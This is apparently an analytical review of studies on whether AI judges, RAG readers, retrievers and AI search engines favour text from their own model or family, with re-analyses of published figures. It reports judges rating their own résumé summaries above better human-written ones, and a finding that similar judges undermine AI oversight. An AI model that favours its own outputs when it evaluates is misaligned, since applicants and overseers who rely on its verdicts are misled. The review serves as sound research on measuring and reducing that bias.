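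If familiar wording drives the preference, removing that wording should weaken it. *Beyond the Surface* tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competing answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The study measures bias as the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which a small panel of other models picks that answer. On 100 pairs, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

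When Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged their own answers against each other's, Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time and Llama chose Qwen's 50.0%. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen underrated them, although it seems to favor itself slightly when compared only with Llama.

The table shows bias in percentage points before and after the rewriting. The researchers report results for the attractive style with the Llama models, which are base models, and for the humorous style with the Qwen assistants.

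| Judge | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

Żatuchin later summarized the reduction as a third to a half, but the published figures range from 30% to 61%. The two larger judges showed little bias to begin with, and a change of one or two points on 500 questions could easily be noise.

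Rewriting might reduce the bias partly by improving the weaker answers, without changing the judge's preferences. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 30% of the time, it will show a bias of 20 points. If rewriting improves its answers so that they deserve to win 40% of the time, the bias falls to 10 points even though the judge still picks at random. This could matter most for weak judges. Qwen2.5 0.5B, for example, had a bias of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, which is about what random picking would produce if Qwen's answers almost never deserved to win.

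The same study also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations. Their biases were then 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the assistant versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. Models trained on the same data should find each other's text more predictable, so the result fits the perplexity explanation. But the researchers did not measure perplexity, and the biases may have shrunk because the training taught both models the same standards.

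Code allows a stricter check on quality, because a program can confirm that a restyled solution still works. Mahbub and Feng changed the style of solutions written by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example by replacing step-by-step loops with more compact expressions, without changing the result of any test. The two models became worse at recognizing their own code and better at choosing the competing solution when it was correct.

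Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea from programs that detect machine writing. Those programs work because a small edit usually raises a text's perplexity for a model much more if that model wrote the text. A judge that rated answers only by predictability would therefore respond most to edits in its own answers, as the judges did in the synonym test.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. Perplexity might also explain this preference, because a judge should find a mistake probable if it would have made the same one. Consistent with this, Awuni and colleagues found that an answer's probability predicted whether the judge would choose it, while its broad similarity to the judge's family in style and meaning did not (p = 0.91). But no one has yet tested whether predictability explains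 the link between shared mistakes and higher scores.

### A causal test in document search

Many retrievers, the models that score how relevant each document is to a search query, rank model-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious causal claim, that low perplexity causes this preference.

In one experiment, Llama 2 rewrote human documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced documents with lower perplexity, and the retrievers scored those documents higher. For one retriever, ANCE, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. Human annotators found smaller differences in quality between the rewritten versions than between those versions and the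 originals.

Small differences in meaning could still affect the scores, so Wang and colleagues also used a two-step regression. They predicted each document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, then predicted its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, the estimated effect of higher perplexity on relevance scores was negative in 16 of 18 cases and significantly so in 10. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but a slightly higher score is enough to move one document above another in search results.

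The regression assumes what it sets out to show. Because its first step uses only the author type, every human document gets one predicted perplexity and every model document gets another. The estimate is then just a ratio:

effect = (average score of model documents − average score of human documents) / (average perplexity of model documents − average perplexity of human documents)

If model documents score 0.2 higher and have a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimated effect is −0.02 per point of perplexity, whatever caused the higher scores. So if retrievers score model documents higher because they are tidier or use more specific words, the method will still attribute the difference to perplexity. The temperature experiment is better evidence because the same model wrote every document in it.

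Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, object that Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with BERT, a general language model, rather than with the retriever itself. Xion and Nejdl reconnected BERT's word-predicting part to each retriever, then counted how often the lower-perplexity version of a document also got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50%. On a collection of scientific claims, the retriever Contriever scored 42.2%, and 46.1% after further training on search queries, so it slightly favored the less predictable version. However, the word-predicting part had not been trained together with the altered retriever, so it may have measured perplexity poorly and pushed the results toward chance.

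Further training also shifted Contriever from favoring human text to favoring model text on the same documents. Huang and colleagues suggest that a retriever could learn to use predictability as a shortcut, because in the large set of search queries commonly used for this training, passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.021 to −0.033, so perplexity explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of that variation comes from differences in topic between documents, so perplexity could still matter more between two versions of the same document.

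Retrievers are usually much smaller than LLM judges and don't give verdicts in words. But their results suggest that training can teach a model to favor predictable text. If so, LLM judges could also learn to do this from examples of answers that people preferred.

### Changing predictability without changing quality

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the judges from their two model families prefer text they find predictable. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then estimated how the judge's choices changed with predictability, holding length constant.

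For each nat by which a story was more predictable than the other in its pair, the OLMo-2 base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to call it better. A typical pair differed by 0.4 nats, so the effect was about 2 points. Training barely changed this preference, with estimates of 4.8, 6.4 and 6.9 points per nat for the three trained OLMo-2 judges. All three Zephyr judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable story. Only the OLMo-2 base model's estimate was clearly different from zero.

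The study used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed a modest change. Training could have strengthened the preference by up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The judges also never read stories from their own family, so the results don't contradict a family preference. They do suggest that predictability has a weak effect on some judges when length is held constant.

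Another problem was that each pair came from two different training stages, and stories from trained models were more predictable but also different in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried three methods of building pairs from a single model, Zephyr's final version, that differed only in predictability. They then rated a few of the stories for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which.

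| Method | Extra surprise, in nats per token | Ratings of the less predictable stories | Ratings of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.03 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Picking ordinary stories that happened to differ | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its text less predictable, perhaps because it turned to apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a language model expects in such a story. The other two methods produced less predictable stories, but some of these stories contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, and a paragraph later the river must have been erased. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they rated. They never showed the pairs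 to the judges because neither method met the minimum standard of coherence they had set in advance.

Their failure shows a weakness in the other studies. If less predictable text is often worse, a judge that prefers predictable text may be right. A regression on perplexity can't distinguish that judge from one that penalizes good but unusual writing. Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment avoided part of the problem, because rewriting an existing document leaves less room for contradictions than inventing a story.

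Researchers could get around this difficulty because a text's perplexity depends on the judge, while its quality does not. They could collect many versions of the same answer, all written by models outside the test, and pick pairs where a Llama judge finds one version more predictable and a Qwen judge finds the other more predictable. If predictability drives the choices, each judge should tend to choose the version it finds more predictable. Differences in quality or length would be the same for both judges, so they could produce this pattern only if the judges weighed them differently. Each judge only has to rank two texts by its own perplexity, which avoids comparing perplexities between models.

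To separate the remaining explanations, the test would then need versions written by each judge and by its sibling, matched in perplexity with versions by other families. Any advantage that remained after matching would be evidence for recognition, or for a shared standard that perplexity does not capture. Including human-written versions and human readers would show how much of the general preference for model text remains at equal perplexity. The permutation test described earlier would require at least five families with two models each.

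Researchers can now run such a study with open-weight models, which let them read the probability of every token. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-4, and for judges with that limitation, only the developer could run the study.

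## Does the pattern hold in hiring, search and retrieval?

Models now screen job applications and read web pages to answer questions, and applicants and page owners may have used a model to write them. Studies of these settings mostly find the same pattern as Laurito and colleagues' marketplace tests. Where models favor machine-written text, they usually favor other models' text about as much as their own.

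### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models came into wide use. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. A judge saw two summaries of the same person, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

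In the study, nine models compared their own summaries with the human ones, and three of them (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) also compared their own with each other's. Bias is the share of choices that went to the judge's own summary minus the share that went to the rival summary, so a bias of 82% means the judge chose its own summary 91% of the time and the rival 9%.

The researchers controlled for quality with a regression that included each summary's length, grammar and tone, and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé. The table gives the bias after these controls. The figures for rival models are calculated from the published coefficients.

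| Judge | Against the human summary | Against rival models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +82% | +5% (Llama), −18% (DeepSeek) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +72% | +12% (GPT-4o), +16% (Llama) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +79% | −3% (GPT-4o), +2% (DeepSeek) |

The three judges' bias averaged 77% against human text and 2% against other models' text. Only DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to other models' in both of its comparisons, although Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that models consistently do so. Even DeepSeek's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's is poor evidence of favoritism, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries more strongly.

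Combining the two contrasts gives a rough matrix of preferences across model families. GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing its own summary were 2.305 against the human one and −0.361 against DeepSeek's. If preferences are additive on this scale, its log-odds of choosing DeepSeek's summary over the human one would be 2.305 + 0.361 = 2.666, meaning it would choose DeepSeek's 93% of the time. The same calculation gives the other cells.

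| Judge | GPT-4o's summary over the human one | DeepSeek's | Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 86% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 89% | 89% |

The diagonal averages 88.7% and the other cells 87.8%, so the own-model premium is about 1 point, close to the 1.3 points Żatuchin found for product descriptions. The estimate is rough because it combines coefficients from separate regressions, and three models are too few for a permutation test.

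The large preference for model-written summaries over human ones may be partly justified. The judge saw only the summaries, while the model that wrote the new summary had read the whole résumé. In one example, the human summary mostly describes the applicant's attitude and the job they want, while GPT-4o's version mentions a degree, two languages and high customer satisfaction. A judge asked to pick the stronger candidate has good reason to choose GPT-4o's version. The regression accounts for this advantage only indirectly, through the overlap between summary and résumé.

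A second experiment mostly removed this advantage by having the models polish the applicant's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove information. GPT-4o's bias against the original fell from 82% to 49%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 78% to 47%. The drop was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B (79% to 69%), DeepSeek-V3 (72% to 64%) and GPT-4 Turbo (67% to 63%). Much of the preference therefore remains when only the wording differs. In comparisons between models, the average bias was about 4%, and GPT-4o preferred the other two models' versions to its own.

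The researchers also had human readers judge quality, with three readers for each comparison and 30 pairs per reader. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama usually chose their own summary over the human-written one even when the readers preferred the other. In comparisons between models, none of the biases measured against the readers' judgments was statistically significant, but the test was weak. Llama's bias against GPT-4o, for example, was 13%, with a 95% interval from −22% to 47%.

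### What the shortlisting simulation can show

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating 30 rounds of screening in each of 24 occupations. Each round had five candidates, each with one summary written by a human and one by the judge, and the judge picked four of the ten summaries. Averaged over the three judges, candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

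The researchers do not explain how they calculated this percentage. If it is a difference between shares, like their other figures, the judge's own summaries took about 2.5 to 3.2 of the four places, compared with the two expected without bias.

The simulation included no summaries by other models, so it can't show that applicants need to use the same model as the employer. The small differences between models in the pairwise tests suggest that an applicant who used another strong model would have gained nearly as much.

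Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to self-recognition, but they did not measure whether the judges recognized their own summaries. In their tests, telling judges to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama, 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. Because that instruction applies to text from any AI, not just the judge's own, the reduction fits a general preference for AI text at least as well as it fits self-recognition.

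The other remedy was a majority vote between the judge and two very small Llama models, which cut the three biases to between 23% and 30%. Much of this reduction probably comes from noise. If the two extra voters flipped coins, the panel would choose the judge's own summary with probability p/2 + 1/4, where p is the judge's own rate. This would halve the bias, but it would also halve the judge's ability to tell a good summary from a bad one. One of the small models showed no preference and the other only a slight one, so they may have voted almost at random in these comparisons.

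### Answering questions from retrieved passages

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model, called the reader, answers a question from documents found by a search. If readers favor text written by their own model, they may repeat its mistakes even when a correct source is available.

The matrix with the largest own-model premium in Żatuchin's re-analysis comes from such a system. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave readers one passage from Wikipedia and one of about the same length that a model had written from memory. They kept only questions for which exactly one of the passages led the reader to the right answer, then checked which passage the reader's answer matched. The score is

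score = (answers from the written passage − answers from the retrieved passage) / (sum of the two)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. The matrix covers questions for which only the Wikipedia passage was right, so a perfect reader would score −1. GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone, but only 18% of them when it also saw its own wrong passage.

Readers followed passages by their own model most, with an average score of 0.595, compared with 0.555 for passages by a sibling model and 0.393 for passages by the other family. These averages produce the premium of 0.148 given earlier. Żatuchin found this premium significant (p = 0.042), but with only two families, the sibling advantage was not significant (p = 0.17).

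These figures may reflect agreement with a passage's claims instead of authorship. Suppose Llama 2 wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its passage will name Sydney, and as a reader it may favor that passage over one that names Canberra because the passage matches its own answer. It would then favor a GPT-3.5 passage with the same mistake just as much. Sibling models trained on similar data probably agree on more claims than unrelated models do, so agreement could also produce the family effect.

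Tan and colleagues tested this by asking each reader the questions without any passages, then keeping only the questions where its answer matched neither passage. The right-hand column below comes from their figures for these questions.

| Who wrote the passage | Average score, all questions | Average score, unaided answer matched neither passage |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own model | 0.595 | 0.575 |
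| A sibling | 0.555 | 0.542 |
| The other family | 0.393 | 0.434 |

The own-model premium falls from 0.148 to 0.104, and a sibling's advantage over the other family falls from 0.16 to 0.11. Agreement therefore seems to explain part of both effects, perhaps a third. Żatuchin's permutation test on the filtered scores gives p = 2/24, or 0.083, because swapping the two Llama models' labels produces a higher premium than the true labels do.

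The filter may also have missed some agreement. A model's unaided answer is only its most likely one, and the passage it wrote might state its second most likely answer, which it would still treat as more plausible than an unfamiliar claim. Another weakness is that the researchers selected questions separately for each pair of reader and generator, so each pair covers different questions (342 to 1,018 after filtering) and the readers did not judge the same passages.

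Every reader also favored passages by every other model, and Tan and colleagues found two causes that have little to do with authorship. The models' passages resembled the question more closely, and they were complete, while the search system had cut Wikipedia pages into pieces of about 100 words. When the researchers let models write longer passages and then cut them to a similar length, GPT-3.5's score on one set of questions fell from 0.75 to 0.49, and the larger Llama 2 model's fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

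### When the passages contain the same facts

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in beliefs by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human passages. Both models then rated all the versions from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings when the instructions asked about quality, for 1,000 questions from each of two collections.

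| Judge and questions | Human passage | GPT-3.5's version | Llama 2's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 4.00 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 3.70 | 3.91 | 3.94 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 3.93 | 4.06 | 4.13 |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 3.54 | 3.86 | 3.91 |

Both judges, including GPT-3.5, rated Llama's versions highest on both collections. Averaged over the two judges, the premium for a judge's own text is slightly negative (−0.01 to −0.02 points). The ratings therefore show a general preference for model text, although the researchers describe it as self-preference.

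When the instructions instead asked how suitable the passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5's preference for model text nearly disappeared, and its ratings of human and model passages differed by at most 0.09 points, which was not significant. Llama still rated model passages 0.16 to 0.56 points higher than human ones, and its own passages 0.07 to 0.12 points higher than GPT-3.5's. The title's claim that models are not biased in retrieval holds better for GPT-3.5 than for Llama.

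In another test, the models answered a question from two equally accurate passages and reported which one they had used. They chose their own passage over the human one 41% to 59% of the time, and over the other model's 41% to 57% of the time. The averages are about 52% and 49%, close to the 50% expected with no preference. The order of the passages mattered more, since GPT-3.5 reported using the first passage more than 70% of the time.

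Chen, Jin and colleagues also paired a model's own passage, altered to contain a false answer, with a human passage containing the true one. GPT-3.5 and Llama followed the human passage in 67% to 81% of cases. This looks like the opposite of what Tan and colleagues found, which was that models usually followed their own wrong passages.

Much of the difference may come from how the models wrote the passages. A paraphrase keeps the structure of the human passage, while the generators in the earlier study wrote a passage to answer the question. When Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose the tailored passage 86% of the time on one collection and 75% on the other, while Llama chose it 38% and 57% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 passages.

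### Do readers work better with text from their own family?

A model might understand text from its own family better even if it doesn't prefer that text. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,391 questions in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. Each question came with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each rewrote the pages in four ways. The table shows how often two smaller models from the same families then answered correctly.

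| Rewriting | Gemma reader, Gemma's text | Gemma reader, Llama's text | Llama reader, Gemma's text | Llama reader, Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section summaries | 79.1% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 70.6% |
| Short snippets for the question | 76.4% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.7% |
| Paraphrases | 79.4% | 80.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Lists of facts | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

Averaged over the four methods, readers were 0.7 points less accurate with their own family's text than with the other family's. The largest difference was for the Llama reader, which was 8 points more accurate with Gemma's summaries than with Llama's. Gemma's summaries were longer, and they kept the answer 97.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for Llama's. Readers from unrelated families, Qwen and Mistral, also did better with Gemma's summaries.

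Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy mostly depends on whether the rewritten text still contains the answer, and that wording has little effect when it does. Their experiment does not test preference directly, because all five pages came in the same version, so the reader never had to choose between authors. A reader might still favor a page written by its own model family when two pages contradict each other.

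### Search systems that write nothing

A search system usually ranks documents with a retriever before any language model reads them. Most retrievers produce only scores, so a preference for model-written text cannot be a preference for their own. Wang and colleagues credit Dai and colleagues with first finding that retrievers built on pretrained language models rank model-written text higher. Dai and colleagues named this tendency "source bias".

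A retriever's bias can change with its training data. Xion and Nejdl trained the retriever Contriever separately on a human-written collection of documents and on a version written by a language model. On their scale, where positive numbers mean a preference for human text, Contriever scored +96.4 after training on the human-written collection and −49.7 after training on the model-written one. As more web text comes from models, retrievers trained on it could favor such text more, which would make it more visible.

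Retrieval models can also learn the bias from ordinary search data that contains no model-written text. Huang and colleagues found that passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the others and differed from them in how specific their words were, much as model-written passages differ from human ones.

### Which pages do AI search engines use?

Search engines such as Google's AI Overview write an answer and cite the pages they used. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built simple versions of such engines with Gemini, GPT and Claude models. They gave an engine five pages for each query and measured how much of the answer relied on each page. They then had Gemini models explain why one page got more space than another and condense the explanations into rules, such as citing sources or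 putting the conclusion first.

The researchers labeled the rules with keywords and compared the engines. Gemini and GPT shared 79% of their combined keywords, and Claude shared 84% with each of them. These percentages are based on only 20 keywords, of which 15 applied to all three engines, two to two engines, and three to only one. Only Gemini favored good grammar and formatting, only GPT favored pages with a purely informational purpose, and only Claude favored paragraphs with a single idea.

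Żatuchin cites the study as showing an engine-specific increment of 1% to 8%, but the researchers' discussion of the rules contains no such figure. They do report that an engine responded best to rules learned from its own choices and that rules learned from Gemini also helped with GPT and Claude.

The overlap may be overstated because Gemini models wrote the rules for all three engines. If Gemini tends to explain any page's success by its clear structure and good sources, the rules will look alike even if the engines' preferences differ. The rules varied more by type of question than by engine. Those for shopping queries shared only 35% to 40% of their keywords with those for the two general sets of questions.

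Wu and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite pages to follow the rules. On research questions, a rewritten page's share of the answer rose from about 20% to 44% with the Gemini engine, 35% with GPT and 31% with Claude. The Gemini engine also gained most on the other two sets of questions. This could be family preference, but the Gemini engine may respond more to any rewriting. When a small Qwen model rewrote the pages for the research questions, the gains were again largest with Gemini and smallest with Claude. But the Qwen model had learned from Gemini's rewrites, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

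### Writing for an unknown reader

A job applicant usually doesn't know which model will screen a résumé. In the estimated matrix of résumé summaries, choosing the wrong model to write with makes a difference of at most about 4 points, while a summary written without a model loses more than 80% of its comparisons with any of the three models' versions. But if every applicant uses a model, nobody gains a place on the shortlist. Applicants whose résumés also go to a person have another reason for caution, because human readers in the marketplace test usually preferred the sellers' descriptions to the models'.

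When someone writes a document that a model will use to answer questions, the main risk is that the answer won't be found. A page should work with models from any family if it states the answer in words close to the question, in a passage that still makes sense when a search system extracts it. The retrieval studies give little reason to have a particular model rewrite the page.

Ranking is harder to plan for because the writer rarely knows what data the retriever was trained on, and that data can determine whether it favors human or model text. If the page reaches an AI search engine, the writer would do better to match it to the type of question than to the engine. For example, the rules for shopping queries call for product details and comparisons of pros and cons, while those for research questions call for explanations of causes.
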